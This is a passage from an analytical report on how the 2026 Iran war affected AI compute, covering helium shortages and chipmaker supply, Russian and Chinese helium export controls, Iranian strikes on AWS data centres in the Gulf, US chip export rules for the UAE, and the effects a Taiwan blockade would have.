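| 90 days | Mid-August 2026 | Early January 2027 | Mid-July 2026 | Late October 2026 |
| 180 days | Early January 2027 | October 2027 | Late October 2026 | May 2027 |

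The formula can also be used to estimate how much of the lost Qatari helium the factories must have replaced. The large factories were still running on 5 December, 248 days after 1 April. For a 60-day stock to last that long, the daily shortfall must have been no more than 60 / 248, or about 24 per cent of normal use. A Korean factory would therefore have had to replace at least 41 of the 65 percentage points it lost, or 63 per cent of its Qatari gas. With a 90-day stock, it would have had to replace at least 44 per cent. The corresponding figures for Taiwan are 73 and 59 per cent.

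A Korean factory could have lasted until December without replacement helium only if it had a six-month stock. A Taiwanese factory with the same stock would still have needed to replace 18 per cent of its lost supply. So unless the largest estimates of stocks are right, factories either found a good deal of new helium or used less of it. Recycling would also offset lost supply, but nobody has published figures on how much helium chipmakers recycled in 2026.

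### Prices, American exports and rationing

Helium was in surplus in 2025 and prices were falling, according to Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom*. Spot prices doubled within three weeks of the outbreak of war and had tripled by October. In China, the commodity data company SunSirs recorded an average price of 189 yuan per cubic metre for imported helium on 30 June, 131 per cent more than on 28 February.

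Spot sales normally make up only about 2 per cent of the helium market, because most buyers have long-term contracts. The spot price therefore overstates what most chipmakers paid. Even at the June price in China, about $28 per cubic metre, a year's helium for the entire chip industry would have cost $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion. That is about 0.2 per cent of the industry's sales in 2021, and a smaller share of its much larger sales in 2026. As with neon in 2022, chipmakers could easily afford the gas but risked running out of it.

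The United States supplied much of the replacement. CBS News reported, using Census Bureau data, that American helium exports had risen 70 per cent since the war began. *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*, an Associated Press report in La Nación, puts American exports in 2025 at 38 million cubic metres. If the 70 per cent increase refers to volume and lasts a full year, the extra supply would be about 27 million cubic metres, or 42 per cent of Qatar's output. If it refers to value, higher prices explain part of the increase and the extra volume is smaller.

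American plants could not produce that much more. They have made about 80 million cubic metres a year since 2021 and are running at their limits. Exports of 65 million cubic metres would leave only 16 million from a year's production for American users, compared with 43 million in 2025. American users are unlikely to have cut back that far, so much of the increase probably came from storage. CBS News reports that some suppliers are drawing on reserves in salt caverns, which will not last indefinitely.

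The gas companies decided which customers got less helium. Kornbluth explained in March that in a shortage they put critical industries first, including chipmaking and medicine. Even so, one of the chipmaker Polar's three suppliers rationed its helium. A laboratory at the University of Chicago fared worse. Its supplier offered half of what it had used the previous year, and a backup supplier later warned that its own stock was running out, so the staff had to decide which machines to give up.

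This order of priority could protect chip production because chipmakers needed only 20 to 24 per cent of normal world helium supply, and about 67 per cent remained without Qatar's output or any replacement for it. The main difficulty was getting sufficiently pure gas to factories in Asia with 200 containers missing.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Early forecasts for the chip industry differed. TSMC told investors in April that it had several suppliers and a safety stock and expected no near-term effect, according to ARY News' *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026). Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was more worried and called helium an overlooked bottleneck alongside electricity, according to Zafar's *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June* (2026). Kara forecast the most severe consequences, beginning with HBM from South Korea.

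| Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chan, citing experts in March: a full-blown helium crisis is unlikely | Broadly right for chipmakers, wrong for some laboratories |
| Kornbluth, March: the first months will probably be the worst | Doubtful, since prices and rationing were still getting worse in the autumn |
| TSMC, April: no near-term effect on operations | Right |
| Kara, June: delivery times for low-priority consumer chips will pass 52 weeks by the third quarter | No evidence that a lack of helium caused this |
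| Kara, June: lack of helium will lead to a shortage of finished accelerators within 3 to 12 months | Not so far, though the period runs to June 2027 |

SK Hynix had said there was "almost no chance" that the shortage would affect it. Reports from the following months support the companies' confidence. At the end of July, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) found that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption to production. In November, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (Marketplace, 2026) quoted Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, who had heard of no company shutting a plant.

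None of this rules out small cuts. A factory can slow a few machines or postpone maintenance without telling anyone, and a listed company has good reason not to alarm its customers. But a large cut at TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix would have been hard to hide because buyers were following deliveries closely.

The war does not seem to have caused the scarcity of AI chips in 2026, since memory prices had started to soar in late 2025, before the fighting. In August, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories* reported that Samsung did not expect a meaningful increase in wafer capacity before 2028, and that both companies were adding production where they could. They would have had little use for extra machines if a lack of helium were holding back the ones they already had. In early December, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked to customers that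 there were no more wafers to share. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* attributes this shortage to demand for AI chips.

The shortage may instead have affected data centres through their hard drives. Makers of high-capacity drives fill them with helium, which lets the disks spin with less drag. Kara reports that gas companies cut shipments to these manufacturers and that drive prices rose by 20 to 50 per cent. Demand for AI storage was also pushing up prices, so the helium shortage probably explains only part of the increase.

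### Russia restricts its exports

In April, Russia announced controls on helium exports that are due to last until the end of 2027. Exporters need permission to sell outside the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs bloc led by Moscow. Kommersant reports that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov or the deputy prime minister responsible for the sector must approve exports, on a proposal from the Industry and Trade Ministry.

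The Russian government said it wanted to secure supplies for domestic users, including makers of optical fibre. The consultancy NEFT Research found that Russia produced almost four times as much helium as it consumed and was not heading for a shortage. The government may still have been sincere, since high prices abroad could have drawn helium away from Russian buyers. The Moscow Times reports that Mishustin had warned days earlier that the war threatened production of semiconductors and AI systems.

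China was the country most exposed to the new permits. Russia exported about 12 million cubic metres of helium to China in 2025. It produced 18 million that year and Russian users took roughly 4.5 million, which left very little for other buyers. Russia's share of Chinese helium imports had risen from 1 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. The permits therefore gave Moscow control over nearly half of China's imported supply, though nobody has published evidence that it refused any Chinese orders.

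Russia might also have replaced much of the lost Qatari helium. Its three main sites have a combined design capacity of about 72 million cubic metres a year, four times their 2025 output. The unused 54 million would equal 86 per cent of Qatar's production. But the European Union restricted imports of Russian helium in 2024, and Chan describes Russian supplies as banned under American and EU sanctions. These controls seem to have blocked a substitute during the shock, but the plants ran far below capacity even before the war and may have technical problems, so this is not proven.

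### What China's ban covered

On 10 July, China banned helium exports with immediate effect. Avcioglu (2026), in *China temporarily bans helium exports with immediate effect*, describes a very short order that named a single customs code and gave no list of countries, exemptions, licensing procedure or end date. The ban therefore applied to every destination. As of early December, there were no reports that China had lifted it.

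China based the helium ban on its Foreign Trade Law, which CISTEC describes as a general law that permits temporary bans for reasons including a shortage at home. The ban applied regardless of the buyer or the use, whereas under the gallium and rare earth controls, officials consider both before deciding on each export.

When asked for the reason a week later, the Commerce Ministry said that China was a major importer and wanted to ensure domestic supply, and that it would adjust the policy as supply and demand changed (MOFCOM, 2026). China Economic Review's *China bans helium exports amid global shortage* (2026), summarising the Chinese business magazine Caixin, attributes the shortages to both the Middle East conflict and Russia's controls. If that is right, the war led Russia to restrict exports, and this helped lead China to do the same.

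The timing of China's helium export ban also fits the renewed fighting. The Standard's *China temporarily bans helium exports as US-Iran tensions flare again* reports that China had already curbed exports of fuel, fertiliser and sulphuric acid, and that its AI industry relies increasingly on chips made at home. American chip controls have thus made a secure supply of factory gases more important to Beijing than it was when Chinese companies could buy from Nvidia.

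The ban probably did little harm abroad. An analyst at the research firm Trivium China knew of no country that depended particularly on Chinese helium and expected only a slight effect. For the same reason, the ban cannot have kept much extra gas in China. It may have mattered more as a safeguard against traders re-exporting imported helium if prices abroad rose further.

### The American designation

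The US Energy Department designated helium a critical material on 23 October. This makes more federal finance available to producers and increases government monitoring. It does not restrict exports or give any buyer priority, so it is much weaker than the Russian and Chinese measures.

According to *Energy Department Finalizes Critical Materials List*, the department had earlier left helium out of its assessment because it considered only materials that end up in the finished product, and helium cools and cleans a chip without becoming part of it. The US Geological Survey had also dropped helium from its own list after 2018 because it considered domestic supply secure. The war showed that a shortage in Asia would draw on the same American plants that supply factories at home, though it did not make Americans dependent on Qatar.

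The Energy Department says that permitting and building a new extraction plant takes years. The government could have drawn on a federal helium reserve in Texas until 2024, when the gas company Messer bought it under a privatisation that Congress had ordered in 2013.

### From dependence on Qatar to dependence on the United States

*US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) found that by July, each of the three was buying more of its noble gases, including helium, from the United States than from any other country. Japan had already bought most of its helium from the United States in 2025. The change was large for Taiwan, since the United States can have supplied at most about an eighth of its noble gas imports in 2025.

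American helium production is also concentrated, although the helium does not have to pass through a war zone. CBS News reports that most of it comes from a single facility in Wyoming. Marketplace says the state produces 20 per cent of the world's supply, which would be a little under half of American output. By either account, a fire or a long breakdown at the facility could remove more helium than Russia produces.

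The political risk is harder to judge. SK Hynix already needs US permission to bring American tools into its Chinese factories. The Trump administration is also threatening Samsung and SK Hynix with higher tariffs unless they expand production in the United States, and Lee reports a proposal for additional duties of up to 25 per cent on Korean products. The United States has not linked helium to either dispute, but Korean negotiators now have to deal with a government that influences Korean chipmakers' access to tools, their main export market and helium, which they cannot replace.

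The United States would hurt itself by withholding helium, because Nvidia, AMD and Google need the chips that Taiwan and South Korea make with it. A gradual decline in exports seems more likely than a deliberate cut-off. If American helium supplies run low, gas companies may favour customers closer to home, and politicians may ask why scarce helium is leaving the country. Micron would benefit if, as Kara expects, it uses domestic helium as it expands in the United States.

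Chipmakers could reduce the risk by spreading their helium orders among the United States, Algeria and eventually Qatar again. Taiwan's dependence on Qatar almost doubled in the four years before the war, which suggests that chipmakers may not do this on their own.

### Natural gas, bromine and sulphur

About 20 per cent of the world's LNG passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the war, and both South Korea and Taiwan burn imported gas to generate electricity. *TSMC no prevé que la guerra en Oriente Medio interrumpa el suministro* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that in April TSMC expected no near-term interruption and said Taiwan had secured enough LNG until at least May and was looking for more. No large chipmaker in either country has since publicly blamed lost production on a power shortage caused by the war. A blockade would strain Taiwan's gas storage much more severely.

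Chipmakers etch silicon with hydrogen bromide, which is made from bromine. Israel is a major bromine producer, and David Pan of the rating agency Moody's listed Israeli bromine with Qatari helium and LNG as supplies that AI chips depend on. This dependence makes chip production vulnerable, but there is no public evidence that a bromine shortage reduced chip output in 2026.

The link to sulphur is weaker still. Chip factories clean wafers with very pure sulphuric acid, which is made from sulphur, a by-product of refineries and gas plants. Russia's restrictions on sulphur exports began in November 2025, before the war. Xinhua's *Russia extends sulfur export ban to bolster fertilizer production* (2026) gives fertiliser supply and food security as the reasons for extending them to the end of 2026. Neither Russia's restrictions nor China's curbs on sulphuric acid have been tied to a stoppage at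 a chip factory.

Carbon dioxide, which factories use in some cleaning steps, caused more immediate concern. In June, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up CO₂ buying as supplies tighten* that South Korean stocks of the high-purity gas had fallen below their normal level. Samsung and SK Hynix bought more, and neither is known to have cut production.

### The strait in early December 2026

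The United States and Iran agreed in June to allow ships safe passage for 60 days. Tensions soon returned, and the US Navy reinstated its blockade of Iran in July. In early December, ship-tracking data showed about seven commercial vessels a day crossing the strait, roughly 8 per cent of the normal number, according to IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Status Today*.

That count misses ships that switch off their tracking signals. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) cites US naval data showing about 32 American-assisted crossings a day in late November, compared with an average of 138 vessels a day in 2025. The true figure is therefore well above 8 per cent, though still far below normal. The article also reports that 17 tankers had been struck since the start of November.

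The United States says its escorted route is open, while Iran says ships using it without permission are legitimate targets. IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* reports that Iran refuses to reopen the strait until the United States meets its conditions.

Even if the Strait of Hormuz reopened at once, chipmakers would have to wait for Qatari helium. In March, before the damage was clear, Kornbluth estimated that some production could resume in about six weeks at best. QatarEnergy would first have to restart its LNG plants. Bringing empty containers back to Ras Laffan, filling them and shipping them to Asia would then take several more weeks. The capacity that Iran's strikes destroyed will take years longer to restore.

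## Gulf data centres under attack and under licence

The Iran war also destroyed compute that was already in use. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. These were probably the first deliberate air attacks on data centres in any war, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). The United States had already agreed to let the UAE and Saudi Arabia buy tens of thousands of its best accelerators. In July, with the Strait of Hormuz still closed to most shipping, it further loosened its export controls on the UAE.

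### Two zones out of three

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out computing from groups of data centres that it calls regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, as Chan (2026) explains in *Iran’s revenge*, and each zone consists of one or more data centres. The zones in a region are far enough apart that a fire or power cut should disable only one, but all lie within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can pass between them almost instantly.

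Spreading work across several zones protects customers only if the surviving zones have enough spare capacity. Suppose each of three zones can handle 100 units of work and normally handles 60. If one fails, the other two can absorb its work by handling 90 units each. If two fail, the third would have to handle 180 units, 80 more than its capacity.

Losing two zones may also stop a database from accepting changes, even though its data is intact. Many databases keep a copy in each of three zones and record a change only when at least two copies confirm it, so one remaining copy is not enough.

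The first hit on AWS's UAE region set fire to a building in the zone mec1-az2, and the fire service cut the power, including the backup generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Later that day, most AWS services had moved their work to the other zones and were recovering, according to company updates copied in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates UAE* (2026). Then a second zone, mec1-az3, failed. By 2 March, customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region, and its main storage and database services were returning many errors, the trade site TahawulTech reported.

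The third zone kept running, but some of its services depended on the two that had failed. AWS said in a statement, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), that water used to fight the fires had caused further damage. AWS advised customers to move their workloads to the United States, Europe or Asia.

Not everyone could follow that advice. Christian (2026) points out in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that many banks, hospitals and government agencies must by law keep their data inside the country. These laws are meant to give a country control over its data, but they also kept that data in data centres within range of Iran's drones.

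Christian also lists outages at three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) said at the time that the damage at AWS might not have caused the banks' problems. A person familiar with the situation later told Reuters that the AWS outages had affected some banking operations, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

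### What Amazon lost

The damage in Bahrain looked smaller at first because only one zone had failed. On 1 April Iran struck an AWS site there again, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). A second zone failed that month and took the whole region offline. MongoDB, a database company that rents servers from AWS, told customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that AWS expected recovery to take several months.

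Instead, Iran attacked again in July. Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guards claimed on the 21st to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Bloomberg compared the Guards' photographs with European satellite images and confirmed damage at two sites, but the images could not show how much, according to Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon*. One of the sites belongs to the Bahraini telecoms company Batelco, which houses AWS equipment there. Sharper images were hard to get because Washington had asked two American satellite companies to restrict them.

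On 15 September AWS said it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in the UAE zone mec1-az2. The damage in Bahrain had exceeded what its multi-zone services "are designed to withstand". Most customers had moved before the losses became permanent. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that work continued on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had kept running in March. AWS plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

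All of these were general cloud sites, which ran ordinary business and government software alongside some AI. cloudonaut's *Worldwide availability of EC2 instance types*, which seems to date from shortly before the war, lists the servers AWS offered in each region. The only accelerators it shows for the UAE and Bahrain are modest ones, suited to graphics and to running trained models. Neither region offered the large servers AWS rents for training, which use chips such as the H100 or Amazon's own Trainium.

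On 5 February 2026, however, AWS added servers with up to eight Nvidia L40S chips to the UAE region, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 G6e instances now available in the UAE region* (2026). Nvidia rates the L40S at 733 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so

TPP = 733 × 8 = 5,864,

or about 37 per cent of an H100's. That is still above the main export threshold of 4,800. Fire or water may therefore have destroyed some controlled accelerators, but Amazon has not said how many it had in the UAE or how many it lost. Nobody has reported the loss of a large AI cluster.

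### Why Iran attacked data centres

Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out what part such centres played in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. This fits poorly with Amazon's account of the first day, in which the direct hits were in the UAE and a nearby strike damaged the Bahrain site. The general accusation that such centres support military work is more plausible, since Kahn reports that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's Claude model. When DefenseScoop asked whether the three damaged sites hosted any military work, AWS did not answer directly.

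In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, the British defence think tank RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, because the drones were accurate enough and the buildings are large. But it thinks Iran was highly unlikely to know whether the sites hosted military work. It suggests that Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, hurt American technology companies and disrupt daily life. After the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia. Iran later claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai (Shilov, *Iran claims it has hit Oracle data center in Dubai*).

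The law of war protects a data centre that does only civilian work. One that also serves an army can be a lawful target if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. An attacker can rarely judge this, because cloud companies do not publish where they run military work and can move it within minutes. Because of this secrecy, civilian customers also cannot tell whether they share a building with a military target.

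### How the Gulf gained access to American chips

Before July 2026 the UAE was in Country Group D:4, a US list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Saudi Arabia and Bahrain are still on it. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to countries in this group, even if the buyer is American.

President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025 and received more than $2 trillion in investment pledges, according to Kahn. During the tour, the United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI and semiconductors. Their largest project is Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi with an announced capacity of one gigawatt. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are helping to build it. Amazon committed $5 billion to an AI hub in Saudi Arabia, which signed its own memorandum on AI with the United States six months after the UAE's agreement.

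Later in 2025 the US government approved the first large purchases. The Gulf business newsletter EnterpriseAM reports that G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, and Humain, its counterpart owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. If each GB300 counts as one accelerator, it does about two and a half times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so each company's approval would equal about 88,000 H100s. At 1,400 watts each, 35,000 accelerators would draw 49 megawatts, about a twentieth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity, so Washington would have to approve far more chips to fill the campus.

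### The rule of 10 July 2026

BIS moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, which consists mostly of close US allies, in the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. Exporters do not normally need a licence to send advanced chips to A:5 countries, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE, except for named recipients.

Some of these recipients can also use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), an exception that covers military goods, satellites and other sensitive items.

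| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | STA? | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | n/a |
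| All others, including other state-owned companies | No | No | n/a |

The final recipient and every end user must be on the approved list, so G42 cannot pass chips to an affiliate that BIS has not approved. Other companies can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

BIS expects the rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year. The number of chips involved could still be very large, because a single application can cover thousands of them.

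The rule also affects how quickly Amazon can rebuild. Before July, it would have needed a licence to replace its L40S servers in the UAE with identical ones. It can now import the same servers, or much better ones, without a licence. In Bahrain, it would still need a licence for chips of that class because the country remains on the D:4 list.

For G42 and Core42, the rule is harder to interpret. Its introduction says they must apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. But the note attached to the list ends their authorisation automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so a company that had become American might still need BIS to act before the deadline. The law firm Skadden's summary, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, by Egan, Leiter and colleagues, gives the deadline as 10 April, but the rule says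 6 April.

The rule also does not define a US company. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that qualifying as one might mean moving the headquarters, coming under an American parent or changing the shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the companies' status without restructuring them, and thinks Washington will tolerate the ambiguity as long as it sees commercial benefit and no evidence of risk.

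BIS gave the war as one of its reasons for the rule, writing that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American name for the campaign against Iran. This is unusually direct evidence of a conflict influencing a chip control. But the war probably strengthened an existing case, because BIS also cited in the rule the technology agreement of May 2025 and the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in September 2024.

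BIS issued the rule four months after the first strikes, but did not mention in it the danger of putting chips within range of Iran. Eight days after the rule's release, Iran resumed its attacks on sites housing Amazon's equipment in Bahrain. BIS also said the UAE would get its chips "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but it did not require exporters to certify this. Exporters must promise not to delay American orders when they sell H200s to China, but not when they sell better chips to G42.

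### How the November rule kept the arrangement

The July rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS was enforcing only for some destinations. In November BIS formally abolished the Diffusion Rule. Without a replacement requirement, the UAE's new place in Country Group A:5 could have freed every buyer there from needing a licence. Holland & Knight explains that the November rule therefore imposed a separate licence requirement on the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only approved entities.

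The approved companies still have to obey the new limit on renting compute to Chinese customers. Under the July rule, approval does not override controls based on a chip's use or user, and BIS placed the rental limit among those controls. If G42 wanted to rent the equivalent of 758 or more H100s to a Chinese developer, its suppliers would need a licence to send it chips for the data centre involved. The purchase approved in 2025 was more than 100 times that size, so G42 could reach the threshold by renting out less than 1 per cent of it.

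### Standing status in the UAE, a licence in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia started with the same number of approved chips as the UAE but now has weaker rights. EnterpriseAM describes the Saudi permission as a licence that the US government can revoke for a particular product or user, and Park says it "may be ephemeral". Saudi Arabia also remains on the D:4 list, so Microsoft needs a licence to send accelerators to Riyadh but not to its own data centre in Abu Dhabi.

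The UAE's status is more secure mainly because BIS would have to change a published rule to remove it. BIS could do this quickly, since it issued the July rule without inviting public comments and put it into force the same day. But a reversal would be public and would affect eight of America's largest technology companies as well as the UAE. G42 and Core42's access is less secure, because BIS could end it by letting the deadline pass.

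Park offers several reasons for the difference. Only the UAE and India are Major Defense Partners, while Saudi Arabia is a Major Non-NATO Ally. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, which may make Emirati compliance easier for Washington to assess. Ties to China do not clearly distinguish the UAE from Saudi Arabia. Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023. G42 has cut its ties with Huawei, but other Abu Dhabi state funds still invest in China.

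Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company, bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, in a $500 million deal. Democrats in Congress have asked whether the deal influenced chip approvals. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, they said they would investigate the question if they won control of Congress.

The approvals of 2025 are weak evidence of such influence, because Humain received the same allowance as G42. That objection applies less to the July rule, which gave the UAE rights that Saudi Arabia did not get. But the Trump family also has business interests in Saudi Arabia, so comparing the two countries has limited value as evidence. The defence partnership and the UAE's help in the war could explain the July rule, but they don't rule out improper influence. Investigators would need records of who pressed for the rule and why.

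### Is the Gulf a good place for AI compute?

Developers chose the Gulf because it has abundant energy, land and money. The Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity, with another 2.2 under construction and 12 in planning, according to figures from the property company JLL cited by EnterpriseAM. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so the emirate funds American AI development as well as data centres.

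Cheap electricity alone cannot justify much risk of attack. Suppose an accelerator and its share of the cooling draw 2 kilowatts, and power costs 3 cents less per kilowatt-hour than in the United States. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, the saving is

2 × 8,760 × $0.03 ≈ $526.

If the accelerator and its share of the server cost $50,000, a 1 per cent annual chance of losing them costs $500 a year on average. Cheap power would therefore offset only about a 1 per cent annual risk of loss.

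Faster construction is a better argument for building in the Gulf than cheaper electricity. An accelerator loses much of its value within a few years, so one left idle for two years until a site in Virginia gets a grid connection may earn far less than one put to use immediately in Abu Dhabi. For a company facing that wait, a few months' delay in the Gulf project would cost more than the savings on electricity.

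A large training site is also more exposed than the regions Amazon lost, because a developer cannot spread one training cluster over three distant zones without slowing it down. The developer can store copies of the model abroad, but it can resume training from the latest copy only if it finds enough accelerators elsewhere. In 2026, with TSMC's capacity sold out, it might have to wait many months for replacements.

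Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, points out that an attacker can take a data centre offline by destroying some of its chillers, without hitting the servers. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, suggested that companies expanding in the Gulf may need missile defences. These would add to the cost of each site and use interceptors that cities and military bases also need.

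Serving users is safer in one respect, because a company can redirect requests to another region if one fails. But users outside the Gulf can reach a data centre there only through a few cable routes. Kahn reports that 17 submarine cables run through the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthis have threatened shipping. Cable damage matters less for training, which needs little outside traffic once the data has arrived.

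Supporters also argue that the chip sales tie the Gulf to the United States and keep it away from Huawei. That argument would be stronger if Huawei could supply the Gulf in quantity, but it cannot yet meet demand in China. Washington could therefore set fairly strict conditions without much risk that Abu Dhabi would switch suppliers soon.

Diversion of chips is a reasonable worry, since the UAE was one of the main routes by which embargoed goods reached Russia after 2022. But a campus with tens of thousands of accelerators is easier to inspect than a chain of small dealers, and removing many of them would leave visible gaps. Remote use would be harder to catch, because a Chinese developer could train a model there through an intermediary without moving any chips.

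The Gulf relies on American chips, most of them from Nvidia, and on software from companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, while American companies are coming to rely on Gulf electricity and investment. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, sees "a genuine lock-in effect" and doubts that even a Democratic Congress would reverse the policy. If he is right, the United States will find it harder each year to withdraw access to chips over a security concern, and may feel obliged to help defend the data centres.

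The strikes have not stopped construction in the Gulf, but companies are spending more on protection. Some Emirati money is going into data centres far from Iran. Core42 is expanding its site at Lake Mariner in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts, and in May it signed a lease for another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. Chips in the United States need no export licence, but Core42 gives up the Gulf's cheap energy.

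## What a blockade of Taiwan would do to AI compute

China has never blockaded Taiwan, so the evidence about a blockade's effects comes from war games, economic models and arithmetic. US intelligence agencies do not think China's leaders plan to invade in 2027 or have a fixed timetable for unification, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. But Chinese forces regularly practise blockading the island, and no other single event could cut off so much of the world's supply of accelerators.

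### What Arizona can make without Taiwan

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking depend on which chips count as advanced. Bloomberg Economics, in a report republished by Insurance Journal (2026), puts it at 62 per cent of world capacity for cutting-edge logic chips (processors rather than memory). CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge* puts it at more than 90 per cent for the most advanced chips used in AI. The higher figure is the better guide for accelerators, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

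Taiwanese companies also supply much of the hardware around the chip. Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers rely on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to Sherry Hsiao's *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Nvidia plans to spend about $150 billion a year in Taiwan, compared with $10–15 billion five years ago, as Telegraph India reports in *China flexes military presence near Taiwan during major global techology event*.

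TSMC's first advanced plant in Arizona, which opened in late 2024, can make the processor dies for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, but TSMC cannot finish the accelerators there. The dies still have to be joined to their memory through a packaging process called CoWoS, and the trade publication I-Connect007 reported in late 2025 that all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan. The American company Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona that will probably open in 2027 or 2028. TSMC's own first packaging plant there will focus on a different process, according to TrendForce, so it would not replace CoWoS.

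If a blockade began today, TSMC's Arizona plant could keep producing dies, but most would go into storage because they are packaged in Taiwan. Intel in the United States and Amkor in South Korea can do similar packaging on a smaller scale, but moving a product to a different packaging process usually takes many months.

TSMC has agreed to add four Arizona plants to its first three by 2028, Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. Even with Samsung's and Intel's new factories, the United States would make only about 10 per cent of the world's chips in 2030, but President Trump expects 50 per cent by 2029. Hsiao doubts that American production will grow fast enough to matter in the AI race, partly because Arizona is short of workers and water.

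### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

In a customs quarantine, China's coast guard would stop and inspect ships, claiming to enforce Chinese law. In a blockade, Chinese forces would try to stop most or all ships and aircraft. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explains in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that international law treats a blockade, but not a quarantine, as an act of war. China therefore has a good reason to call almost anything it does a quarantine. An invasion would probably include a blockade, missile strikes and an attempt to occupy the island.

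Even a quarantine could stop accelerators from leaving. They are light and valuable enough to travel by air, and Bloomberg Economics thinks China might make aircraft bound for Taiwan declare their cargo or land in China for inspection. If China did the same to departing flights, Nvidia might leave its accelerators in Taiwan rather than let Chinese officials handle chips that Washington forbids it to sell to China.

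A mild quarantine might do much less damage. In one scenario in Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, the conflict lasts several weeks and American warships escort merchant vessels through without incident.

| What a chip factory needs | Customs quarantine | Blockade | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights to carry chips out | Delays, or a halt if exporters refuse inspection | Almost none | None |
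| Gas and coal for electricity | Fewer deliveries, because some shipping lines stay away | Only what convoys bring | Ports and power stations under attack |
| Chemicals, gases and spare parts | Slower deliveries | Mostly existing stocks | Existing stocks, if they survive |
| Staff and foreign service engineers | Most can stay | Foreign engineers hard to replace | Many unable or unwilling to work |

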